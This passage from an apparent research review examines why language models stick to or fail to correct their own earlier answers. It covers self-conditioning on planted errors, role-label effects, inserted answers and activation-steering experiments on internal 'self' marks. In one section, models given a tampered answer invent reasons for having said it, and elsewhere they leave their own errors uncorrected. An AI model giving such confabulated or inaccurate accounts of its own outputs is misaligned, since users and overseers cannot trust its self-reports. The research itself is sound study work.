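Sinha and colleagues count a step as correct if it follows from the total the model had given, so this isn't caused by an early mistake carrying over into later totals. For example, if the correct total is 40, the model wrongly says 45, and the next word is worth 12, they count 57 as correct.

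The researchers tested whether models make more errors simply because the context gets longer or because it contains their own earlier errors. They call the second effect self-conditioning. To separate the two explanations, they replaced the model's earlier answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. The context was the same length in every case, so any difference in accuracy at turn 100 had to come from the errors.

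Both long contexts and self-conditioning reduced accuracy. With a perfect history, small models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, while very large ones, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect. But accuracy fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose, even in the largest models. Greater size therefore mostly solved the long-context problem but did nothing to reduce self-conditioning.

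That makes sense if self-conditioning is a side effect of training models to work out what kind of text they are in and continue it, since larger models are generally better at this. When the text is a conversation with an assistant that keeps making mistakes, the most likely continuation is another mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe this as a drift towards a personality that makes errors, which is close to the earlier example of a model that estimates whether the speaker is careful or reckless. The planted errors might instead have misled the models about the task, by suggesting that the totals weren't supposed to be exact.

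Either way, this is a looser kind of self-consistency than in the latitude experiment, where Gemma 3 gave consistent answers. Here the model becomes consistent only in how reliable it is, and its new errors don't have to agree with the old ones.

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the context was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step didn't eliminate self-conditioning. Asking it to check its answers helped somewhat but didn't eliminate it either. Reinforcement learning may have trained the Qwen3 models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely text. The models may also have ignored their earlier answers, since the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns and the current-turn reasoning that the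 researchers read didn't refer to those answers.

Removing earlier turns from the context was a simpler remedy that also reduced self-conditioning in the ordinary models. It works well for a running sum, where the model needs only the latest total, but most conversations depend on more of the earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues report that self-conditioning also causes failures in more realistic tasks, including simulated household chores and online shopping.

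Reasoning may help less on questions whose answers can't be calculated from scratch, such as whether a town should build a bypass. A model reasoning about such a question might easily start from what it said before. Even on questions of fact, reasoning doesn't always remove the influence of an earlier answer. The o1-preview model also reasons before it answers, and it still kept its answers more often when it could see them.

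## Experiments that change only who is said to have written the text

A model may stick to its earlier answer because the answer is good, or because its style is easy to continue. Researchers can rule out both explanations by keeping the words identical and changing only the role label or the stated author. Suppose the sentence "The bypass would halve journey times" appears in the user's message in one conversation and in the model's own message in another. Its truth and style are the same in both, so if the model challenges it more often in one of them, the cause must be where the sentence appears or who seems to have written it.

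A model shows self-preference when it favours its own text over different text by someone else. It shows self-attribution bias when it rates the *same* text more favourably if the text seems to be its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, point out that self-preference can be harmless, because a strong model's own answers may be better. Self-preference may also be less common than people assume. Guey (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent*, found little or none on tasks with checkable instructions, though the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about 13 percentage points. Self-attribution bias is much closer to self-consistency pressure, because it depends on who appears to have written the text.

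### The same mistake in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) planted identical mistakes in users' messages and in models' own replies. In one example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is. In the first version, the user's message also says that the answer is 3, and the model replies with a polite and rather long correction. In the second version, "The answer is 3" is inserted at the start of the model's reply. The model could go on to correct the mistake, but it stops there.

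The test used 286 trivial questions like this one, 1,313 multi-step maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had introduced errors, and 448 problems with errors that models had made in writing solutions. Tsui ran it on 14 open-weight models that had no special training in reasoning, and measured each model's "blind spot", the proportional drop in its rate of right answers when the mistake was its own instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 90% of the time after a user's mistake and 32% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 1 − 32/90, or about 64%. The average across the 14 models was 64.5%.

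Because this is a relative measure, it can look large even when the model rarely corrects anyone. On the hardest set of problems, Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 38.2% of users' errors and 8.0% of its own, a blind spot of 79%. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7% of users' errors and 42.7% of its own. Its blind spot was smaller, at 57%, but the gap in percentage points was much larger. This is arguably a stranger failure, since the model could plainly produce the right answers.

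The two versions also differ in where the mistake appears in the conversation. When the mistake is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply to someone who may want an answer, but when it is in the model's own message, the model has to add a correction to text that already looks finished. A model that stops after "The answer is 3" hasn't defended the answer or even been asked about it. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker's role from the position in the conversation, and limits the claim to roles, not authorship.

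Planted errors don't show how often the problem occurs in practice either. Tsui therefore took errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's errors. The models then corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the test. They may have been unable to spot the rest under any label. So the label explains at least a few per cent of the real mistakes that these models miss, and possibly more, but these results don't suggest that it explains most of them.

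### "Wait" and a change of apparent speaker

Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors planted in its own text. Adding "Wait" raised this to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The improvement shows that the knowledge needed to correct the errors was available, but not fully that the model can detect its own mistakes, because "Wait" keeps the message from ending and is a cue that something is wrong with it.

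Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training data. Ordinary datasets for training assistants consist mostly of polished answers, and the typical example contains no "wait", "however" or similar word that might introduce a correction. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of those datasets, its blind spot fell by 76%, even though over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths. Models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none. Similarly, the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested on running sums were not affected by their earlier errors.

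Tsui also tried to change the model's internal representation of who was speaking without changing the text. At each word, a model computes a long list of numbers that represent what it has read so far. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, Tsui recorded these numbers at the end of each error and calculated the average difference between errors labeled as the model's and the same errors labeled as the user's. Subtracting this difference while the model processes its own error should make the numbers more like those for a user's error.

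The models then corrected themselves more often, and the rate rose as Tsui increased the strength of the change from 1 to 3. A random change of the same size mostly had no such effect, and neither did a change in the opposite direction. The difference came from one set of problems but also worked on the other two, so it probably relates to roles in general rather than to a particular kind of sum. At a strength of 5, Llama sometimes produced the marker that opens an assistant's message before correcting the error, as if everything so far had come from the user.

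This is good evidence that the apparent speaker affects whether a model corrects an error, at least in two fairly small models. But something else must matter too, because adding "Wait" worked very well even though it barely moved either model in the direction Tsui had found (by less than a tenth of the weakest strength used). A model can apparently start correcting itself without first treating its words as someone else's.

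### Copying a wrong claim out of the model's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) dealt with the problem of the unfinished message by asking the model, in every version, to audit its reasoning and name anything that looked wrong. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's written reasoning. In the baseline version, the audit request came next. In the others, they first added an exact copy of the claim in an outside role, as a user's message, a calculator's output, or a "memory" in the system's instructions, and left the original in the reasoning.

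The study tested nine models on arithmetic and logic puzzles, in 12 combinations of model and task. A claim counted as corrected only if the model explicitly identified it as wrong.

| Model and task | Corrected with the claim only in its own reasoning | Corrected with a copy in the best outside role |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93% (user) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 87% (memory) |
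| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 17% | 70% (memory) |
| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40% | 90% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53% | 93% (user or memory) |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, arithmetic | 53% | 83% (memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B with reasoning, arithmetic | 77% | 93% (user or memory) |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside role produced a statistically significant gain, and the largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. In nine of those 10, a gain remained significant after correction for the 48 comparisons. The sizes of these gains are uncertain because each combination had only 30 problems, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 18 points either way. Picking the best of several roles also tends to exaggerate the gain. The researchers excluded problems on which the model had corrected the claim without being told to check.

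Reasoning models had less room to improve. The improvement for gpt-oss-20B could easily be due to chance, and Qwen3-30B improved significantly only when the copy appeared as a memory. DeepSeek-R1 corrected every claim in every version, but the test had only 10 to 13 problems per version.

The memory does more than show the model which claim to check. Chen and colleagues tested this by putting the second copy in the same position but labeling it as more of the model's own reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B then corrected 23% of the claims, compared with 17% at baseline and 70% with the memory.

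The role label alone may not have been enough either. Putting the claim in plain brackets or an ordinary tag, with no change of role, raised the rate to between 33% and 40%. When the claim appeared in the system's instructions, the rate was 30% with a meaningless tag, "xqzy", and 63% with the tag "retrieved". Much of the gain therefore seems to have depended on a word identifying the kind of source, and the official role did little without one.

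The wrong claim also led to fewer wrong final answers than the low correction rates would lead one to expect. In the baseline version, Llama-3.3-70B never explicitly rejected the arithmetic claim, but its final answer was right 70% of the time because it had worked out the correct value without mentioning the error. When the claim was presented as a memory, the model rejected it 87% of the time and got 57% of the final answers right, a drop small enough to be due to chance. None of the outside roles significantly improved final answers for Llama or Qwen. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had no practised way of singling out and rejecting one of their own statements. A memory gives them a source to name, as in "the memory says 96, which is incorrect".

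That makes the main result weaker evidence of pressure to agree with oneself, because a model that silently corrects a wrong number has not stuck to it. A more relevant reverse test used arithmetic problems that Qwen2.5-72B had already solved correctly. The model adopted a false claim about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. This is hard to reconcile with the many silent corrections, though the two tests selected their problems in opposite ways. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true and not check it raised adoption of outside claims from 3.3% to 70%.

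If these results extend beyond sums and puzzles, persistent memory may not restore the pressure to stay consistent that a reset removes. A note that the assistant advised against the bypass would normally return as a memory, and the model might treat it as a claim to check rather than a position to keep.

### Trusting the user over itself

According to Chen and colleagues, *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that when the user and the assistant make different statements about the same thing, most models trained to follow instructions favour the user's. One might expect the opposite from a model that readily corrects users.

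The two findings may be compatible, because a model can check arithmetic but often can't check what users say about their own lives. If a user says her house is on Mill Lane and an earlier assistant message says it is on Church Street, nothing in the model's training could show which is right, and the user is in a better position to know. But if she says that 5 × 16 is 96, the model can work out the answer itself. Training assistants to be helpful could easily teach them both to believe people about their own lives and to correct their arithmetic.

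Pan and colleagues' result also shows that self-consistency pressure has limits. Models seem relatively unlikely to challenge a statement labelled as the assistant's when nobody contradicts it, but they tend to favour the user's claim when a user does. Gemma 3 behaved similarly towards the adviser in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

### Disowning an inserted answer

Models sometimes reject words that experimenters attribute to them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published by Anthropic in October 2025, describes experiments on this. Researchers showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically said that it had been an accident.

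Nothing in the text marks an answer as inserted, so the model can detect an insertion only by estimating how likely it would have been to give that answer. It might compute this estimate afresh from the question or use what it had already computed before the answer appeared.

To find out which, the researchers added the internal pattern that normally goes with the word "bread" at a point before the answer. The model then tended to accept "bread" as intended, and sometimes invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Adding the pattern after the answer had no similar effect. So the models seem to rely at least partly on traces of what they had been about to say. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this most strongly, but Anthropic describes such abilities as highly unreliable and dependent on context.

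(The invented reasons resemble those people give in choice-blindness experiments. In both cases somebody has tampered with the evidence about an earlier choice, and the explanation fits the tampered version.)

Newer models also have a limited ability to recognize text they didn't write. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted answers that contradicted models' stable preferences on trivial matters, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned between 9% and 35% of these answers, depending on how they were inserted, and never disowned one of its own. Models rarely said that anything was wrong unless asked, but they often went back to their usual preference. An unfamiliar preference mainly led them to abandon the answer in this way, whereas an unfamiliar style mainly led them to disown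 it.

Experiments with inserted answers may understate the pressure to stay consistent with answers a model would really give, because the model can abandon inserted answers that are out of character. Researchers can reduce this problem by inserting only answers that the same model gave to the same question in another run.

### Habit, familiarity and recognition

At least three things could make a model treat text differently when it seems to be its own.

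The simplest explanation is a habit learned in training. Developers train models to continue the assistant's messages and respond to the user's, so a model may carry on from any text labeled as the assistant's and examine any text labeled as the user's, whoever wrote it. The habit seems to be strong. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reviews research in which models that had to play the user still tended to write long, polite messages full of explanations. The habit explains most of Tsui's results without any sense of authorship, since the models hadn't written the planted errors. It also explains why a few thousand training examples could remove so much of the blind spot.

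Familiarity, by contrast, depends on the words. A model can predict its own writing more easily than others' writing. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B answers to 20 prompts, some written by Llama and some by four other models, and measured how certain it was about each next word. It was more certain when reading its own answers, even when they appeared as a user's message or without any role labels. The assistant label increased its certainty further. Each of five models was more certain about its own text than about any of the others', so the result wasn't just due to Llama's writing being unusually predictable.

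Before its training as an assistant, Llama showed almost no such advantage for its own text, and the labels affected it only modestly, so both effects seem to come largely from that training. Familiarity could well contribute to self-preference, but it can't explain why a model corrects "The answer is 3" in one place and not in another, because the words are equally familiar in both.

Self-recognition would require the model to work out that it wrote a text and to treat the text differently for that reason. The best evidence that models can do something like this is that they disown inserted answers. But they detect whether they would have been likely to write the text, which is not quite the same as whether they did. G. and Lindsey also found that the internal process Llama used to report an inserted answer was different from the one that affected its certainty. A model might therefore find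 some text familiar and still deny having written it.

### Naming the author and moving the text

When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 that its first answer had come from another model, its tendency to keep that answer almost disappeared. If models only followed habits about roles, being told this should have made no difference. But Khullar and colleagues found that stating who wrote a text had little effect on how models judged it, and that the text's place in the conversation had a much larger effect.

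These findings may be compatible, because telling a model that it didn't write a text is different from telling it that it did. A model may assume by default that an earlier answer is its own, and the words "another model wrote this" could cancel that assumption. But "you wrote this" might not create the same assumption about text in a user's message. Similarly, a woman might stop defending a letter in her own handwriting if she learned it was forged, but she probably wouldn't start defending a stranger's letter because someone told her it was hers.

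The amount of text may matter too. Unlike Gemma 3's single-letter answers, a long passage contains many clues to who wrote it, which could easily outweigh one sentence about its author. The two studies also measured different things. Gemma 3 had to decide whether to keep an answer, and a model can discard another model's answer without judging it to be worse.

One experiment could test these explanations together. Researchers would put the same text in either the model's message or the user's, tell the model that it wrote the text, that another model did, or nothing about the author, and use both single-letter and long answers. If habits about roles are responsible, moving the text between messages should have an effect whatever the model is told. If the model is drawing conclusions about authorship, a statement about the author should have the most effect when the text itself contains few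 clues to who wrote it. Researchers should also ask for the same kind of judgement every time, preferably on questions with no known right answer, such as whether to build the bypass, because most of the evidence on role labels so far comes from mistakes on questions that have one.

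## Measurements inside the models

Two models can give the same second answer for different reasons, and the answers alone may not show those reasons. With an open-weight model, researchers can also read the numbers it computes while producing an answer, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. Two studies from late 2026 used this method to examine the role of earlier messages. Armstrong looked for what carries the influence of one answer to the next. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, looked for what marks a message as the model's own.

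### Directions, and how to add or remove one

A model's internal state at each token is a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates it. Suppose the list had only three numbers and was (5, 2, 1) just after the model answered yes and (1, 2, 4) just after it answered no. Subtracting the second list from the first gives (4, 0, −3). This difference is a direction, because it shows which way and how far to move from the "no" state to the "yes" state.

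Researchers add the direction by adding some multiple of (4, 0, −3) to the state. Adding it once to the "no" state gives the "yes" state. They remove the direction by moving both states to the same point along it, without changing anything else. Here both could become (3, 2, 2.5), so later layers would receive the same state whichever answer the model had given.

A model's real internal states differ in many ways at once, and a direction averaged over many questions fits each question only roughly, so removing it may have little effect. Tsui's steering test on planted errors subtracted a direction of this kind. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers added a direction for "ocean" to a Claude model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. It said that it didn't, and that the ocean remained calm. Very strong additions produced garbled text, so a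 good experiment also tries random directions to check that the result isn't just due to damage to the model.

### A first answer fixed in advance

People's answers to a survey question can depend on what came before it. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him right after Al Gore. Gore's rating fell from 68% when he came first to 60% when he came second. An experimenter can choose how a model answers the first question, which a pollster can't do with people.

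Armstrong chose 120 subjects, divided equally among activities, foods, animals and social groups, and wrote six yes-or-no questions for each category. The questions about chess, for example, include whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is dangerous. Pairing the questions about each subject in both orders gives 3,600 ordered pairs. Armstrong instructed 22 open-weight models to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey, inserted a yes or a no as the answer to the first question, and measured the log-odds of a yes to the second.

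Coupling is the log-odds of a yes to the second question after a yes to the first, minus the log-odds of a yes to the second after a no to the first. If a model says yes to the second question 70% of the time after a yes and 50% after a no, the coupling is ln(0.7 / 0.3) − ln(0.5 / 0.5), or about 0.85. A positive coupling means that the first answer makes a matching second answer more likely, and a negative one means that it makes a match less likely.

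Log-odds can make a trivial change in probability look large when the probability is near 0% or 100%. If the chance of a yes is 99.5% after a yes and 99.9% after a no, the coupling is −1.6, almost twice the size of the one in the first example, though the chances differ by only 0.4 percentage points. Such near-certainty is common. In about two-thirds of the pairs that Armstrong used to test the instruction-tuned models, the model gave a single answer to the second question a probability of at least 99% when asked that question alone. Kang similarly inserted first answers in one small Qwen model. For 17 of 18 question pairs, that model gave a single answer a probability above 99% in over half of the places where Kang measured its answer.

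In 21 of Armstrong's 22 models, changing the first answer still shifted the probability of a second yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. In the other, the very small Qwen3-0.6B, the average shift was 71 points.

### One direction for chess, tomatoes and lawyers

For each question, Armstrong subtracted the model's state after a no from its state after a yes. The more similar the resulting directions were for two questions, the more positive the coupling between the two questions tended to be, with correlations from 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model. This relationship was almost absent in most copies of the models with random weights, so it seems to come from training.

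Armstrong then averaged the directions into one per model and removed it at every token across a range of layers. At most 17% of the coupling remained in any instruction-tuned model, even for questions the model had been unsure about. Removing a random direction left between 75% and 106% of the coupling. This suggests that answers on different topics, such as chess and lawyers, influence the next answer largely through the same direction.

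This channel may only register whether the last answer was yes or no, rather than an internal urge to stay consistent. Removing it also changed some models' answers to single questions, where they had no earlier answer to agree with. Qwen3-4B switched its answer on about a third of these questions and Qwen3-1.7B on 40%, although 16 of the 19 instruction-tuned models kept at least 90% of their answers. Armstrong concludes that the channel carries part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no.

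(Those figures come from a gentler version of the edit that leaves the first token alone. Many models direct most of their attention to that token, and editing it did serious harm in a few of them. Gemma-2-27B became about 15 times worse at predicting ordinary text by the usual measure, but only 10% worse when Armstrong spared the first token.)

Armstrong always put the first answer in the model's own turn, so the experiment can't show whether the model was staying consistent with its own answer or responding to a nearby "yes", whoever gave it.

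### When a yes makes the next yes less likely

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, fewer than half of the couplings were positive, whereas most should be if an earlier answer simply created pressure to agree with it. The table covers the three base models, which were not trained as assistants, and some of the instruction-tuned ones. For the last column, Armstrong added a fixed amount of the shared "yes" direction after a no and counted the questions for which this made a second yes *less* likely.

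| Model | Pairs with positive coupling | Questions that respond in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 93% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 48% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 63% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 74% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 52% | 14% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later release from the same base | 12% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 19% | 88% |
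| Gemma-2-27B, instruction-tuned | 47% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 36% | not measured |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 36% | not measured |

A negative coupling can be consistent. Someone who calls a tomato a fruit should be less willing to call it a vegetable, and someone who thinks most bankers are overpaid may be less inclined to think them honest. But such pairs make up only about a third of the total even by a generous count, too few to explain a model in which 88% of couplings are negative. The percentages also count tiny and large couplings equally, so they are a better measure of how often the influence is reversed than of how much the reversal matters.

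Training as an assistant seems to be part of the cause, since the share of positive couplings fell in all three families that had a base model for comparison. The two releases built on the Qwen3-4B base had shares of 52% and 12%, so the details of that training must matter a great deal, but three families are too few to show which ones.

The instructions can matter too. When Armstrong told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 that it was a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%. Keeping the survey role but asking for "true" or "false" gave only 18%, so the change came from the role and not from the words "yes" and "no". A model imitating a poll respondent might predict a mixture of answers and so be less likely to repeat its last one. That can't be the whole explanation, because only 33% of Llama-3.1-8B's couplings were positive even in the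 assistant role. In the other four models that Armstrong tested with both roles, the share rose by 17 percentage points in one and changed by no more than about 3 in the rest.

Moral licensing is a possible counterpart in human behaviour, but saying that chess is a game would not give anyone permission to deny that it is a sport.

These results are compatible with the experiment in which Gemma 3 kept its answers about latitudes, because Gemma 3 had to answer the *same* question again, whereas these models answered a different one. A model could repeat an opinion without changing its other opinions to match. If so, an early answer would do little to make the model's values coherent, even if the model stuck to that answer.

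Larger models also depend less on a few attention heads to pick up the earlier answer. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The ten most important heads accounted for all of the coupling in the three smallest instruction-tuned models, but only 28% to 40% of it in the models with 70 billion parameters or more. Findings about particular components in small models may therefore not apply to large ones.

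### A mark on the model's own messages

Li and colleagues studied whether a model's internal state distinguishes its own messages from others'. They took 150 short, neutral texts and placed each in a conversation as the assistant's message, the user's message or a system message. The researchers had written the texts, so "own" means only that the text appeared under the assistant label.

They then measured how far apart the internal states were for the three versions. If the user and system versions were 2 units apart, for example, and the assistant version was 6 units from each, the model would be treating the assistant's message as a special case rather than only distinguishing the three labels. Li and colleagues call this pattern the self-index. They count a model as having it if the assistant version stands out in at least 80% of test texts at some layer beyond the first third of the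 model.

Of 25 open-weight models from 14 developers, 13 had the mark. The researchers also asked each model who had written each message. They defined self-reference, a model's recognition of its own messages, as answering "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for the others. All seven models that met this threshold had the mark. Six others had the mark but not self-reference, and 12 had neither. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would have the mark would be 0.004. However, this calculation treats the models as independent, and some are closely related, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

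The models that passed as "recognising" their own messages did so at very different rates. When allowed to reason first, gpt-oss-120b classified 97% of assistant messages as its own and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, although it classified only 17% of assistant messages as its own and at most 5% of the others. GLM-4.6V-Flash, which had the mark at every layer, narrowly failed, classifying 9% of assistant messages as its own and none of the others.

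### Removing and creating recognition

The link could still be a coincidence, so Li and colleagues edited the mark in six of the seven models that passed, including one both with and without reasoning. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. To remove the mark, they replaced the assistant message's values along those directions with the values the same text had as a user message. To add the mark, they did the reverse.

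After the direction was removed, no model attributed more than 7% of the assistant's messages to itself. Installing the direction made models attribute messages labelled as the user's to themselves, though less reliably. The share of these messages that Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning attributed to itself rose from 4% to a little over half, but the share for GLM-5.3-Flash rose by only about 3 percentage points. Random directions had much smaller effects. The edited models still got at least 93% of answers right when asked for the last number in the message or for an unrelated multiplication, so the edits hadn't simply damaged them.

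*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes earlier work by Ackerman and colleagues, who found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that could make the model claim or disown arbitrary texts. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), a strong edit along one direction made a model claim nearly every summary it read, and the opposite edit made it disown nearly every one, whether the model or a person had written it. Such directions may control whether a model says it wrote a text but have little to do with whether it did, so being able to change its answer doesn't show that it knows what it wrote.

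Li and colleagues therefore also used a guessing game in which they never asked the model who wrote anything. One player, the setter, secretly picks a number, and the other guesses it. In one message, the writer claims to be the setter, and the researchers put that message under either the assistant's label or the user's. The user then tells the model to take its turn. The model should reply "Go ahead" if it is the setter and guess a number if it isn't. Before the main games, the researchers ran a short check and excluded models that played the same way under both labels.

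Removing the mark from gpt-oss-20b's own announcement lowered the share of games in which it acted as the setter by 53 percentage points, and installing the mark in the user's announcement raised that share by 56 points. With one sentence added to the rules, these changes were 36 and 72 points. The edits affected Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning much less. Removing the mark had no effect, and installing it raised the share by 5 or 25 points, depending on the rules. Across all the models and rules that passed the check, 13 of 18 edits changed the model's role in the predicted direction, and the other five had no effect.

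The mark therefore does affect what these models do, but some of them must have other ways to work out whose message it was. The edits didn't change the role labels, for instance. The game comes closer than the direct question to testing whether a model keeps to something it said earlier, but the rules required the model to act as the setter. It could do this by working out which player it was, without feeling any pressure to be consistent.

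### A mark or an empty reasoning section

The software that formats a conversation often adds more than a label. In Qwen3.8-27B's format, for example, it inserts an empty reasoning section before each earlier assistant message. When Li and colleagues left this section out and turned reasoning off, the model answered "you" for 10% of its own messages, down from 79%, and the mark disappeared from most layers. With reasoning on, the model still claimed 63% of its messages.

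All seven models that passed the recognition test have formats that add something to the assistant's messages. Two older Qwen models with the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B have formats that add nothing, and neither has the mark. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from training, perhaps training as an agent that has to keep its own records apart from everything else. The difference in format is an obvious alternative explanation.

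Format can't fully explain the results. In gpt-oss-20b, hiding the added tokens from the rest of the model reduced the rate of "you" only from 77% to 61%, and in gpt-oss-120b it made almost no difference. Google's Gemma-4-31B, whose format adds no such tokens, failed the main test but recognised its own messages when they came after a user's request, as they would in an ordinary conversation.

### Answers the model would not have given

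Inserted answers are a problem for Armstrong's study. The same questions appear first and second equally often, so in about two-thirds of the pairs, the model would have given one of the two inserted answers less than 1% of the time. When a question has such an unlikely answer, its direction partly reflects the difference between an expected answer and a very surprising one.

G. and Lindsey compared a model's internal state when it read conversations containing its own replies with its state when another model's replies had replaced them. The directions that tracked the model's surprise and uncertainty were almost unrelated in the two cases. A direction that Armstrong measured with inserted answers may therefore differ from the one involved when a model reads an answer it gave itself. The insertion might also cause some of the negative couplings. When Wang and colleagues inserted a whole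 earlier answer that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preference, the model returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases without identifying the answer as foreign. Nobody has tested whether inserting one-word answers has a similar effect.

Armstrong also asked only for short yes-or-no judgments, mostly from a model playing a survey respondent. A model might arrive at a considered answer differently, for example about whether a town should build a bypass. Both studies needed access to the models' internal states, so neither covers the leading closed models.

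Neither study shows that a model wants to be consistent. Armstrong measured an influence that often works against agreement. Li and colleagues measured whether a model can tell which messages are supposed to be its own, an ability it could use to correct those messages as well as to defend them. The two studies tested different models, and nobody has yet combined their methods. Researchers could insert a first answer as Armstrong did, remove the mark identifying it as the model's own, and measure the coupling again. If the coupling shrank, the model's second answer would depend partly on who appeared to have given the first. If it stayed the same, any yes or no in the conversation would probably have the same influence, whoever gave it.

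## Long conversations and systems with lasting memory

Most experiments on models so far have used a few short questions, but people work with language models for hours at a time, and some systems keep notes from one conversation to the next. A small pressure to agree with earlier answers could build up over dozens of replies, or the rest of a long conversation could outweigh it. When a model's behavior changes over a long conversation, the cause could be its own earlier text, what the user writes, or the length of the conversation.

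### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 tasks that each fit in a single message and split them into pieces. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the numbers one message at a time.

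Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, splitting the instructions over several messages reduced scores by an average of 39%. Listing the same pieces in a single message kept scores at 95% of the original, so the rewording wasn't the main cause. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same task more than doubled. The two reasoning models did no better than the others.

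Part of the explanation resembles self-consistency pressure. Models guessed at missing details, gave a complete answer too early, and kept relying on it after the user supplied the real details. Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the instructions on four of the six kinds of task.

| How the user gave the instructions | GPT-4o-mini score | GPT-4o score |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
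| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

Restating all the necessary information in the last message recovered about half of the loss. GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when the same list opened a new conversation, so something earlier in the conversation was hurting its performance. The model's premature answers are the obvious explanation, but the user's fragmented messages and the extra length could also have contributed.

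*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the problem to a misunderstanding instead. The simulated user never corrects a wrong guess, so the model may take the next piece of information as a sign that its guess was right.

Newer models still have the problem. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that splitting tasks over several messages lowered eight models' accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, although GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 kept at least 85% accuracy in coding. In another test, the user proposed a change to the task and then accepted or rejected it. Accuracy fell by 5.6 points after an accepted change and 8.1 points after a rejected one. If models were simply sticking to their original plan, accuracy should have fallen less after a rejected change. The losses were about as large when a single message contained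 both the proposal and the decision, so the model had no earlier reply to stay consistent with.

### Replacing the model's replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (they are a different team from the one that studied how models mark their own messages). In 2,973 finished conversations based on Laban's tasks, they replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its final answer again.

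The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. Splitting the instructions had lowered the five models' scores by an average of 0.186, so replacing their replies recovered about a seventh of the loss. For 264 conversations, the researchers also repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was almost the same with short replacements (0.069) and long ones (0.068), so it came from removing the replies' content, not from shortening the conversation.

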